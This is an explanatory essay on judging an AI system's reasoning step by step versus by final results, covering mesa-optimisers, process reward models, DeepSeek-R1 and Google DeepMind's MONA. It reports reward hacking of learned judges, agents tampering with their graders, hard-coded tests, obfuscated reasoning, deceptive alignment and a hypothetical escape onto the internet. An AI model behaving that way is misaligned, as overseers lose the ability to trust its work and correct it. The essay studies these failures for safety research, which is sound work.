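# Judging a learned system's reasoning without first finding its objective

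## A system's reasoning and a system's objective

In machine learning, engineers build a system by adjusting numbers instead of writing out rules. An engineer picks a neural network (a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters), a way of scoring its output, and an algorithm that changes the parameters to raise the score. Nobody writes into the network what it should pursue, or whether it should pursue anything.

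An overseer therefore has two different things to judge. The overseer is whoever judges the system and gives it feedback, whether a person, another model, or a person helped by models. The first thing to judge is the reasoning by which the system reaches its answers, much of which today's language models write out in words. The second is the goal, if there is one, that the finished system has come to pursue. AI safety researchers disagree about whether the overseer has to find the goal first. Many people assume so, because it seems odd to grade an agent's steps without knowing what the agent is trying to achieve.

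### What training selects

In reinforcement learning, the kind of training that matters most for agents, the system attempts a batch of tasks and a reward function scores each attempt. An algorithm called gradient descent then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the moves in high-scoring attempts more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely. The process repeats with each new batch.

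In the basic version of this loop, the network never receives its score as an input. It acts, its parameters change, and it acts a little differently the next time. Readers debating the forum post *Models don't get reward* pointed out exceptions. Many designs include a second component that learns to predict reward, and Decision Transformers take reward as an input. The point still holds for the common designs, and another post, *Reward is not the optimization target*, describes reward as something that "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". The same post claims that such agents will not come to value reward above all else. That claim is stronger than the loop supports, because the loop does not rule out a desire for reward, even though it does not install one.

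The standard example of the gap between a score and a goal is a video game. As *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) recounts it, the agent received a reward if and only if it collected a coin, so there was nothing wrong with the reward. But throughout training, "collect the coin" and "go to the end of the level" called for much the same behaviour, and the agent learned to go to the end of the level. When the experimenters put the coin somewhere else, it still went to the end. This failure is called goal misgeneralisation, which means competently pursuing the wrong goal in new situations after behaving well in training. *Goal Misgeneralization*, by Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), gave several examples in deep learning systems. One reader of *Models don't get reward* objected that this is just overfitting, the ordinary failure of fitting too closely to the training examples.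 Perhaps so, but the agent could still run and jump well, and skilled pursuit of the wrong goal is worse than a loss of skill.

### Feedback on results and feedback on steps

The score can depend on different things. Outcome feedback depends only on the final result, and process feedback depends on the steps by which the system got there. The textbook-style survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the two side by side. For a task $x$, reasoning steps $z_1, \dots, z_T$ and a final answer $y$:

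$$R_{\text{out}}(x, y) = \mathbf{1}\{\text{Verifier}(x, y) = \text{correct}\}$$

$$R_{\text{proc}} = r_1(x, z_1) + r_2(x, z_1, z_2) + \dots + r_T(x, z_1, \dots, z_T)$$

The outcome reward is 1 if a verifier accepts the answer and 0 otherwise. The process reward is the sum of the scores $r_t$ for each step, where each score depends on the task and everything written so far.

An overseer who reads a whole transcript but rewards only the final answer has still given outcome feedback. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) points out that a learner under outcome supervision may have the complete record of what happened at every step, but it lacks a label for whether each step was valid.

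*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives a clear example of faulty reasoning that outcome feedback misses. A model trained on final answers alone was asked how many masks Tyrion uses in two days if he changes his face mask two times every time he goes out and goes out three times a day. It correctly answered 12, but its solution included the meaningless statement that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day". Outcome feedback gives this solution full marks because the final answer is right. For process feedback, the researchers asked human annotators to find the first major mistake in a solution, defined as a step that is false or that must be undone to reach a correct solution. They counted the steps before the mistake as correct, and the mistake and all later steps as incorrect.

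Uesato and colleagues noticed that this distinction can blur, because a person who grades a step might be judging the step itself or relying on how similar steps have tended to turn out. In the second case, past results still influence the grade. The research organisation Ought gives the James Webb Space Telescope as an example of trust based on the process itself. Engineers had no record of similar telescopes to go on, but they expected it to work because its deployment followed a well-understood plan built from well-understood parts.

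### When a system has an objective of its own

Training can produce a system that behaves as though it had a goal. Whether it has one in any stronger sense depends on its internal workings. The usual vocabulary for discussing this comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used tic-tac-toe to explain the paper's idea in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019).

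Suppose we search through possible computer programs for one that plays tic-tac-toe well. Early on, the search finds a program made of rules of thumb, which takes the centre square if it is free, completes a line when it has two marks in a row, and blocks the line when its opponent does. Much later, the search finds minimax, an algorithm that plays out every possible continuation to the end of the game and picks a move from which the opponent cannot force a win. Minimax contains a test for what counts as winning and searches the possible moves for those that pass. The rules of thumb contain no such search and are only the product of the search through programs.

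Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside it. A mesa-optimiser is a *learned* system that does this, and its mesa-objective is the objective it uses in that search. ("Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta", because a mesa-optimiser is one level below the training algorithm, which is itself an optimiser.) The programmers choose the training algorithm's objective but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever objective training found that produced good scores.

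Tic-tac-toe is small enough that simple rules are enough for perfect play, so, as Hubinger and colleagues remark, training need not produce a mesa-optimiser for it. A sufficiently complete rulebook and a minimax program could make the same move in every position, so observing games could never show which one was playing. Whether a system is an optimiser depends on its internal workings. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser because it doesn't search for anything.

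A system's behavioural objective is the goal it appears to pursue, inferred from its behaviour alone. Formally, it is the objective that a perfect version of inverse reinforcement learning, the technique of working backwards from actions to a reward function, would recover. Everything has a behavioural objective, though a bottle cap's is just to "behave like a bottle cap". On the podcast AXRP, Evan Hubinger gave the example of OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2 at a roughly professional level. Its behavioural objective was clearly to win, but he guessed that internally it was mostly a collection of heuristics with no very coherent objective.

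The strict definition of a mesa-objective excludes systems that pursue a goal without running an explicit search for it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) therefore uses a looser notion of internally represented goals, which includes implicit representations that do the same job as an explicit objective. The term "internal objective" covers this broad category. It means the goal, if any, that the trained system pursues, which may differ from the goal it was trained on.

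### What there is to read

Besides a system's behaviour, an overseer can examine its chain of thought and its activations. The chain of thought is the reasoning a language model writes out before its answer, in ordinary language that anyone who understands the task can read. Activations are the numbers the network computes internally while it processes an input, and nobody can read those directly. Shah compared looking at them to looking at the electrical signals in his brain. Researchers instead use tools such as probes, which are small classifiers that each detect one property, such as deception, from activations.

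Uesato and colleagues warned that a model's written reasoning does not necessarily represent its internal reasoning, because most of the computation may happen in the activations. Faithfulness is the degree to which the written reasoning reflects the computation that produced the answer. Monitorability is the degree to which a reader of the reasoning can detect the behaviour of interest. It is a weaker requirement, since a chain of thought could leave out most of the computation and still let a reader detect every attempt at cheating.

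An objective differs in kind from either of these because it is a conclusion somebody draws, and even a perfectly legible system can mislead the person drawing it. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, invented the example of a badly written maze program with a variable called `my_utility`, which holds the length of the path, and another called `my_maximizer`, which minimises. The program finds the shortest path. A reader whose tools reveal the variable names but not what the code does with them would report with some confidence that the program looks for the longest path.

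### Two coding agents

Suppose two coding agents are given the same broken program, a function that counts the days between two dates and goes wrong in leap years. An automatic checker decides whether to accept the repair. One agent aims to produce working code, while the other aims to get the checker's approval. In training the checker is good, so a sound repair is the surest way to get approval, and both agents write the same thing. They run the failing test, notice that every failing case spans the end of February, find the line that assumes 28 days, replace it with a proper calendar lookup, and run the tests again.

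An overseer can grade these steps without knowing the agent's objective. The overseer can use the program and the transcript to check whether the failures all span the end of February, whether that line assumes 28 days, and whether the replacement handles 1900, which was not a leap year. In the formula for process feedback, $r_t$ depends on the task and the steps so far, not on the agent's objective.

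The absence of the aim from the formula is also what makes the feedback blind. The same task and the same steps give the same score, whoever wrote them. Bayes' rule shows how complete the blindness is:

$$\frac{P(\text{approval} \mid \text{steps})}{P(\text{working code} \mid \text{steps})} = \frac{P(\text{steps} \mid \text{approval})}{P(\text{steps} \mid \text{working code})} \times \frac{P(\text{approval})}{P(\text{working code})}$$

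If both agents were equally likely to write these steps, the first fraction on the right is 1, so reading the steps does not change the odds, even over a thousand flawless transcripts. Outcome feedback does not change them either, because the agents' repaired programs are also identical.

All of this depends on the two agents' steps matching. Suppose a later checker runs only three tests, and the approval-seeking agent writes a repair that recognises those three dates and returns the expected numbers. That step is visibly bad, so the overseer can mark it down at once, still without a view on the agent's motives. Step-by-step feedback can therefore distinguish the agents whenever their written steps differ and the overseer is competent to see the difference.

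Researchers call the second agent's behaviour reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) defines this as the degree to which a model represents its grader and conditions its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. The paper likewise notes that when the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeker and a model that shares the developer's intent produce identical outputs. In a more troubling variant, deceptive alignment, a system deliberately matches the intended behaviour in training to keep a different objective from being corrected.

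Real systems may fit neither description. The forum post *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* adds the "kludge", a system with a bundle of habits that scored well in training, such as hard-coding test cases, without having the score itself as a goal. So the inference also fails in the other direction, since catching an agent fooling its checker does not show that it aims at approval. During an evaluation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, for example, an investigation found that much of the activity of roughly 1,200 agents went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), which recounts the episode, correctly adds that this does not establish how the agents came to behave that way.

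### Feedback, correct feedback and assurance

The question "Can an overseer judge the reasoning without finding the objective?" combines three tasks that may have different requirements. The least demanding is giving any feedback at all. An overseer needs only some steps to read and some standard to judge them by, and the date-counting example shows that the overseer can do this without knowing the agent's aim.

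Giving *correct* feedback is harder, though much of the difficulty is unrelated to the agent's objective. An overseer who forgets that 1900 was not a leap year will approve a faulty repair from either agent, and can avoid the mistake by learning more about calendars. The objective can matter more when an agent opens the file that contains the checker's tests. An agent whose objective is working code might do this to make a careful repair, while one whose objective is approval might do it to find out what the checker will accept. If the standard is whether the step belongs in a sensible repair, both agents should get the same feedback. If the standard is whether rewarding the step will make the agent safer to use later, the correct feedback may well depend on why the agent took it. How much an overseer needs to know about the objective therefore depends partly on which standard the overseer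 uses.

Assuring that a system is safe means making a claim about steps it has not yet written, in situations that may not resemble training. The matching transcripts make this difficult because they are equally good evidence for an agent that will go on repairing programs and for one that will stop as soon as checking becomes less careful. More marks of the same kind will not help. Reading the reasoning or the activations more closely might, but training can produce obfuscation if it also penalises what this reveals. Obfuscation is a change in reasoning or activations that hides a behaviour from a check without removing the behaviour. One precaution is a held-out check, a test that is never used in training, so that training cannot adapt to it.

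Assurance may not require knowing a system's full objective. The overseer of the two coding agents needs either evidence that tells them apart or safeguards that make the difference between them harmless. Learning what each agent aims at would tell them apart, but a narrower finding might too, such as that an agent repairs programs just as carefully when it has good reason to believe the checker is switched off. If the agent can affect only a copy of the program, and a competent engineer then reads that copy line by line, the overseer may not need to know which of the two agents is at work.

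## The case for judging each step

People who favour judging each step claim that engineers can build a system in which a hidden objective would have little room to form and would bring little advantage. They do not usually claim that judging steps reveals a system's objective. Stuhlmüller and Byun made this case for Ought in 2022. They credited any new ideas in it mainly to Paul Christiano and to Jon Uesato, whose experiments on mathematics came out later that year.

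### Short steps and no final score

Suppose someone wants to know whether iron supplements will help or hurt them. Stuhlmüller and Byun would rather have a system copy the steps of a careful reader than train a whole network to map such questions straight to answers that people rate highly. The system clarifies what kind of iron and which benefits the person has in mind, then searches for candidate papers. It checks whether each paper reports a randomised trial on people similar to the person asking, with an acceptable risk of bias. It discards the papers that fail and summarises the rest. If none are left, it relaxes the question and tries again. Stuhlmüller and Byun admit that this process is far from great.

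Each piece of a long task should make sense alone, so that a person can demonstrate it, or grade the system's attempt at it, without waiting to find out whether the whole task succeeded. Splitting long tasks into such pieces is called factored cognition, and Ought regards it as the fundamental problem in building systems of this kind.

One practical advantage of judging each step is that it doesn't require waiting for results. Nobody can grade a thirty-year forecast in time to train on the grade, and the same is true of a lot of policy and research. Data on what keeps people watching videos is easy to collect. If all feedback comes from results, AI will get better at holding attention than at long-term forecasting.

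The other advantage is safety. Any outcome that engineers can measure is a stand-in for what people want. For a capable enough system, tampering with a sensor or corrupting an institution may become an easier way to raise the measure than doing the job. Ought gives the example of an adviser on business decisions. If its training depends on later returns, the training rewards any way of producing good-looking returns, including ways that nobody would have approved. Engineers could instead train the adviser to imitate decisions that look good in advance to a supervisor who has analyzed them thoroughly with AI tools. The returns would then have no effect on the score, so faking them would not raise it.

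Uesato and colleagues make the same argument with the example of an assistant that can nudge its users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. Training the assistant on total reported satisfaction rewards this nudging. If it is trained instead on users' ratings of individual actions, it could still nudge them, but training does not select for nudging because an action is not credited with the higher ratings it causes later. A later training method, MONA, builds on this separation between an action's score and its consequences.

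Judging each step protects only the final measure. The judge can still be misled by a step that looks better than it is. Judging steps also takes more expertise than reading off a result. Uesato and colleagues give the example of computer chip layouts, where engineers can optimise directly for power consumption and area, but grading the design process would take detailed knowledge of chip design.

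### Less room for a hidden objective

Stuhlmüller and Byun also argue that process-based systems carry a lower risk of inner misalignment, in which a trained system pursues an objective other than the intended one. They think this failure is most likely when a model can hide extensive knowledge from its overseers, as though it had developed new branches of science that the overseers could not follow. A component that does one small job with limited computation and memory does less computation that nobody can read, so it has less room to hide such knowledge. They claim only that this helps "on the margin", and see it as complementing research that tries to read the internals of networks.

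The protection that a modular design gains from limiting opaque computation depends largely on its components being small. A language model that writes out its reasoning appears to work in small steps, but the whole network computes each one. The model in Uesato and colleagues' experiments had 70 billion parameters, and marking its steps individually did not make the network any smaller. Marking each line of a chain of thought therefore does not provide the same protection by itself.

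Modular systems can also be hard to understand, even when each part has a clear role. MuZero, a system that reached expert level at Go, chess and shogi, has one network that turns observations into a state, another that predicts how actions change the state, and a third that predicts the value of a state and the next move. Ought points out that training adjusts these networks together to raise the expected reward, so the "state" need not correspond to anything a person would recognise.

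Ought concedes that systems tend to drift toward end-to-end training. Engineers can almost always do better on any single metric by training the parts together, but then nobody can interpret the parts in isolation. In computer vision and language processing, end-to-end training replaced the structured systems used at first. Ought does imagine a way to prevent this, in which one part of a process-based system reviews every proposed change and rejects any that would make a component's purpose less clear.

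A commenter asked why the people maintaining the system would add such a reviewer, given the pressure to optimise for results. The commenter put more hope in reuse, since a generic vision network can serve many different robots and spread its training cost across them. Another replied that maintainers also have a reason to care, because a system optimised only on outcomes may misbehave in conditions unlike its training. These were guesses about incentives, and in 2022 nobody had much evidence either way. The authors called it "up in the air" which tasks would be judged by their steps and which by their results.

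### How a step gets a score

Most experiments on judging steps use a simpler arrangement than Ought's. One language model writes a solution line by line, and another, called a process reward model, scores each line. (An outcome reward model learns from final answers instead.) The process reward model learns from labelled steps, which researchers have obtained in several ways.

Human annotators can label each step, but they are slow and expensive. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes the cheaper methods that followed. Math-Shepherd, by Wang and colleagues (2023), has a model write several continuations from a step and scores the step by how many of them reach the right answer. If six out of eight do, the step might get a score of 0.75. OmegaPRM, by Luo and colleagues (2024), uses tree search to produce such labels on a larger scale.

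These labels measure whether a step tends to lead to the right answer, not whether it is valid. The nonsensical step in which Tyrion goes out "6 face masks" a day would probably score well, because the obvious next move is to multiply by two days and get 12. A reward model can therefore score every step and still give feedback based on outcomes. *LeanPRM* instead takes its labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and uses them to train a verifier for proofs written in ordinary language. This ties the labels to validity, at least for reasoning that has a formal version.

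*Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) gives a common rule for scoring. For a question $Q$ and steps $s_1, \dots, s_T$, let $E_t$ be 1 if step $t$ contains an error and 0 if it does not. Then:

$$r_t = p_\theta(E_t = 0 \mid Q, s_1, \dots, s_t)$$

$$R = r_1 \times r_2 \times \dots \times r_T$$

The step score $r_t$ is the probability, according to a reward model with parameters $\theta$, that step $t$ is free of errors, given the question and everything written so far. The solution score $R$ is the product of the step scores.

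As an invented example, a 60-litre tank is one-third full and a pump adds 5 litres a minute. How long does it take to fill the tank? Two solutions might score as follows:

| Step | Solution A | Score | Solution B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The tank holds 20 litres now | 0.98 | The tank holds 20 litres now | 0.98 |
| 2 | It needs 60 − 20 = 40 more | 0.95 | It needs 60 more | 0.10 |
| 3 | 40 ÷ 5 = 8 minutes | 0.97 | 60 ÷ 5 = 12 minutes | 0.90 |
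| Product | | 0.90 | | 0.09 |

Solution B fails because of one bad step. Its last step still scores high because the division is correct given the line before. Uesato and colleagues label everything after the first major mistake as incorrect, so under their labels the last step would score low too. The last score would then already cover the whole solution, and multiplying the step scores would count the same mistake twice.

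The way step scores are combined can change which solution scores higher. Multiplying them penalizes long solutions. Fifty steps at 0.98 each come to 0.36, which is lower than the 0.49 for two doubtful steps at 0.7 each. Adding them favors long solutions, because every extra step with a positive score raises the total. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), which compares reward schemes on small language models, uses the proportion of correct steps, but padding can still raise this score. Solution B has two correct steps out of three, and adding seven trivially true lines would raise its score from 0.67 to 0.9 without fixing the incorrect step.

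The main technical attraction of step scores is that they help with credit assignment, which means working out which parts of an attempt deserve the credit or the blame. Final answers give a very coarse signal here. GRPO, the algorithm that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1, is a good illustration. As *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains, the model writes 16 solutions to each problem, and solution $i$, with reward $r_i$, gets an "advantage" that compares it with the group:

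$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

If four of the 16 solutions are right, and the only reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right solution about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every step in a solution gets the same number, so an error that happened to cancel out still gets +1.73. Correct algebra before a single slip gets −0.58, whereas a process reward model can penalize the slip itself.

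### Two experiments in mathematics

Uesato and colleagues ran the first comprehensive comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a task in ordinary language. They used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers, 7,118 for training and 1,319 for testing. They measured final-answer error, the share of problems with a wrong answer, and reasoning error, the share of *right* answers whose working contains at least one wrong step according to human annotators. They measured the two separately because an answer key can be used to filter out wrong answers but not right answers reached by bad working.

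The most outcome-based version of the model saw five worked examples in its prompt, wrote its own solutions, and trained on those that reached the right answer. The most process-based version learned to imitate human-written solutions step by step. In testing, the model wrote 96 solutions per problem, and the final answer was either the most common one or one chosen using a reward model's scores. Some versions also trained on solutions that a reward model had selected.

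| Training | Choice among 96 solutions | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
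| Human-written solutions, then outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human-written solutions, then process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Outcome feedback and step-by-step feedback lead to similar accuracy on final answers. Outcome feedback needs only one to four tokens (word fragments) of supervision per question, while a written solution needs hundreds. The two methods differ in the quality of the reasoning they produce. Without a reward model, nearly a fifth of the outcome-trained model's correct answers rested on faulty steps.

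In the bottom two rows, a reward model trained only on final answers did about as well as one trained on human labels for each step, so these results don't show a clear advantage for process feedback. Uesato and colleagues found that the outcome reward model's scores agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. They suspect that recognising a bad step is easier for a model than working out the answer.

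The comparison between those rows is also very noisy. The annotators had labelled only 1,560 solutions to train the process reward model, so the researchers started it from the outcome model's parameters. The reasoning error rates were measured on 200 correct answers per model, and the 3.4% could be anywhere from 0 to 6.8%, depending on whether both annotators or just one had to object. The gap between 3.4% and 3.8% therefore doesn't justify a ranking.

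*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) applied the method to harder problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. The team gathered 800,000 human labels on individual steps, compared with the 9,856 that Uesato's team had trained on, and released them as a data set called PRM800K. Step labels produced a better reward model than final answers did, and the process-supervised model solved 78% of a representative subset of the test problems. Active learning, in which researchers pick the most informative solutions for people to label, made each label more useful.

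These results are good evidence that feedback on steps makes written mathematics more correct, but they don't show what the models aim at, because different aims would have produced the same steps, as with the two coding agents. In GSM8K, a model can only write lines of working. It has no checker to tamper with and no users to manipulate, and Uesato and colleagues say that the dataset's limited scope rules out studying certain safety problems. The 3.4% reasoning error is the share of right answers, about one in thirty, that were reached through a bad step, not the chance that the model has the wrong objective.

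Even the finding about correctness may not hold outside mathematics. In mathematics a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so rewarding correct answers indirectly rewards good steps. Uesato and colleagues expected the results of step feedback and answer feedback to differ more in domains where bad behaviour is rewarded, as when manipulating users raises their reported satisfaction. Step feedback would matter more there, but it would also be harder to give, since annotators would have to recognise manipulation instead of arithmetic errors.

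### Why some developers went back to final answers

DeepSeek's R1 was the clearest sign that step-level rewards were not going to become the standard. DeepSeek trained an early version, R1-Zero, by rewarding only correct final answers and correct formatting, both checked by fixed rules. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The finished R1 scored 97.3% on MATH-500, a set of problems from Lightman and colleagues' work. R1 and the models in that work are very different, so their scores are not a fair comparison of training methods, but R1 did show that a developer could get strong reasoning without paying anyone to mark the steps.

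*DeepSeek-R1* lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons. First, it is hard to define a step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether a given step is right, since models may label steps poorly and human labelling does not scale. Third, when a learned reward model supplies the reward, the model being trained learns to exploit it, and retraining the reward model takes more computation and complicates the training process. The paper adds that these failures do not show the approach cannot work, and that process reward models are good at picking the best of several finished solutions.

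That last concession largely reconciles DeepSeek's experience with the earlier successes. When a reward model only picks among 96 finished solutions, its mistakes have limited chances to affect the result, but training on its scores thousands of times amounts to searching for those mistakes. Uesato and colleagues did train on their reward models' choices, but for at most five rounds, each of which stopped early. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps. Rounds and steps are different units, but R1-Zero's training optimizes much harder against whatever supplies the score.

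*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes an example of this exploitation. The researchers were training a model to write critiques, with a process reward based on how closely they resembled critiques written by people. Late in training, the model learned to repeat identical critiques. Its responses became extremely long, and its process reward kept rising while its outcome reward fell. The researchers fixed this by telling the scorer to check for repetition first, but that doesn't address other exploits the model might find.

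This is a problem for the original argument. Ought wanted to judge steps so that there would be no final measure to game, but its supervisor was a person with good tools. The practical substitute is a learned model that scores every line, and its score is a new measure to game. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that checking final answers by rule had removed the gaming and opacity of learned judges, and that process reward models bring both back at each step. It proposes replacing the learned judge with a program that checks whether each step meets a declared specification. This check needs no step labels, but it can only cover properties that someone has managed to specify.

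DeepSeek also rewarded some features of the reasoning itself. R1-Zero's chains of thought were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so for R1 DeepSeek added a reward equal to the proportion of words in the target language, even though this made performance slightly worse. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the harmlessness reward also covered the whole response, including the reasoning. Both rewards put pressure on what the model writes while reasoning, which can lead to obfuscation, even though neither marks a step as valid or invalid.

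Judging only final answers does not suit every task. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes DeepSeek's choice to judge them largely to the kind of task, since a program can check answers in mathematics and code but not in creative writing. Final answers are also not enough for proofs, because the reasoning is the result. In November 2025 DeepSeek went back to judging reasoning for proofs. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a trained verifier that looks for problems in a proof, a further check on whether those problems are real, and a proof-writing model trained to find and fix problems before it finishes.

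Outcome feedback may also teach models to guess instead of derive, even where answers can be checked. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examines models that reach right answers on science benchmarks by guessing a candidate and verifying it. It conjectures that they do this because a reward for the final answer makes guessing strictly better than giving up and does not distinguish a derivation from a search. The paper says a controlled training experiment would be the natural test. If the conjecture is correct, the paper's remedy is to penalise the process as well as the outcome.

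Much recent work therefore combines process and outcome rewards. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* tests weighted averages in which the process reward makes up 90%, 50% or 10% of the total. Posterior GRPO, described in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), rewards good reasoning about code only when the final program is correct. *VeriGate* (2026) accepts that step scores improve credit assignment but argues against naively relying on them as the main reward.

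Step-level judging has also slowly spread beyond mathematics. *PRO-Step* (2026) observes that research on process reward models remains concentrated on formal reasoning, where logic determines whether a step is correct. It trains a model to judge answers that draw on retrieved documents, where each step must follow logically and have support in the passages. The model explains its reasons before giving a verdict. *BioPRM* (2026) does something similar for the steps of laboratory protocols, and cites earlier work in science and medicine. But such judges can be unreliable. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites evidence that existing process reward models typically failed on mathematics harder than GSM8K and MATH, and did worse than ordinary language models prompted to act as critics.

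Judging each step is hardest for agents that act in the world. Whether one action in a long task was correct often has no clear answer, and *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* notes that process reward models for agents have to estimate it from the eventual outcome. Long tasks are also where Ought most wanted feedback that did not depend on outcomes.

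## The case for approving actions before their results are known

"Process-based supervision" refers to two different proposals. Ought's version relies on short, readable steps that leave little room for hidden computation. The other version allows any amount of hidden computation but never rewards an action based on its later results.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, took a long time to see the difference. In *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* (2023), he recalls hearing about the idea from Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk who had cited Ought's post. Byrnes pictured an AI system designing a cheaper lidar (a laser distance sensor) for cars. The system thinks, prints a proposed step, carries it out, then repeats the process. Now and then people pick a printout at random, work out how good the proposal is, and train the system on their verdict. Byrnes objected that people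 can read only what the system prints, although the method's appeal is that everyone can read what it is doing. The system might spend its thinking time planning an escape onto the internet, and then print whatever would help. He thought relying on readable printouts was more like hoping this wouldn't happen than having a plan to prevent it.

He first guessed that the proposal implicitly relied on limiting how much the system could compute out of sight. After a 7,000-word comment thread with Karnofsky, he concluded that it didn't. A system could brainstorm unobserved for five hours and then propose sending an email, and this would still count as process-based supervision in Karnofsky's sense, as long as the system had no internet access or human contact during those hours. The essential restriction is on the training signal. People judge the proposed email, and training adjusts the thinking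 that led to it using that judgment, without using anything that happens after the email is sent.

In January 2025 a team at Google DeepMind published this second proposal as MONA, short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. In a comment on Farquhar, Lindner and Shah's announcement, Byrnes asked whether it was the same idea he had described. One of the authors said yes and, like Karnofsky, traced it back to Paul Christiano. By then the old name, process supervision, had changed meaning. David Lindner, a member of the team, told Filan on AXRP that people who use it for reasoning models now usually mean rewarding individual steps while still optimising for the sum of the rewards. He expected the new name to change meaning too in about two years.

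### The training rule

Let $s_i$ be the situation at step $i$, $a_i$ the agent's action, $r_i$ the reward for that step and $T$ the last step. Ordinary reinforcement learning pushes the agent towards the action with the highest expected total:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-i} r_T\right]$$

The discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, can make later rewards count for less. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, replace this total with two terms:

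$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval, a forecast of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The formula does not include later rewards. Training scores step $i+1$ when the agent reaches it, but credits none of that score to step $i$.

The agent can still learn to carry out long projects, because the overseer considers how useful an action will be later when deciding whether to approve it. In ordinary training, the algorithm finds by trial and error which early actions lead to high rewards, including actions whose value nobody could have explained. Under MONA, an early action gets credit for its future usefulness only if the overseer expects it to be useful.

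To make that forecast, the overseer can ask the agent to justify its action, or spend thousands of hours researching the likely consequences. But they must score the action before seeing how it turns out. This rules out labels like Math-Shepherd's, which come from final answers. MONA also differs from the usual way of training on step scores, which is to add them up. Adding them lets an early step earn credit for the high scores it makes possible later, even if a careful judge gives every score.

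### A two-step example

Suppose nobody has a reliable checker for the earlier example, the function that counts the days between two dates. The agent first writes ten tests, which an overseer scores. It then writes the function, and its score is the share of its own tests that the function passes.

The agent is bad at leap years. It can write thorough tests, some of which span the end of February, or easy tests in which both dates fall in the same month. Both sets are correct. The overseer likes the easy set slightly less, because ten tests of the same kind seem a bit thin, but has no idea that the agent could gain anything from them. With invented scores and no discounting ($\gamma = 1$), the two choices compare as follows:

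| First move | Score for the tests | Later score for the code | Credit under ordinary training | Credit under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Easy tests | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 0.7 |

Given the same scores from the overseer, ordinary training reinforces the easy tests, and the agent ends up with a perfect score and a function that fails in leap years. MONA reinforces the thorough tests and then trains the second step on that step's own score, so the agent still has a reason to get better at leap years.

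The overseer's slight preference matters a lot. If both sets had scored 0.8, MONA would not have changed whatever habit the agent started with. If the overseer had preferred the easy set, MONA would have reinforced choosing it.

Farquhar and colleagues also prove a general version of this result. They say an agent has a control incentive over a quantity if it can raise its score by influencing that quantity. Under ordinary training, the agent has such an incentive over every later situation and reward. Under MONA, it has one only over the next situation, the immediate reward and the approval. The theorem describes what training rewards, so it doesn't rule out an agent that pursues later rewards for some other reason.

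### Tests, loans and a blocked camera

The team built three settings in which cheating takes more than one step, and gave ordinary training and MONA the same feedback in each.

The first works like the example above. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google, writes ten tests for a simple Python problem and then writes the code. A fixed copy of the model scores the tests for validity and correctness but not for coverage. The code earns a score for the tests it passes, minus a small penalty for length. Gemini was so good at these problems that the researchers had to tell it it was a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement.

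Over ten runs of each method, the ordinary agents learned to write trivial tests and trivial code. In Lindner's example of a counting problem, the test is an empty list with the answer zero, and the code always returns zero. These agents earned more reward than the MONA agents but did worse on tests that the researchers had held back. The MONA agents also tried easy tests during training but didn't learn to rely on them.

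Filan asked why they didn't, since an easy test is just as correct as a hard one and shorter. Lindner thought the scoring model probably had a slight bias towards comprehensive tests, even though its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team never ran a version that rewarded only strict correctness. Lindner defended the scoring model as a fair stand-in for a person who can't fully evaluate tests but finds repetitive ones odd. That seems reasonable, but it means the result depended on the scoring model slightly favouring the right kind of test.

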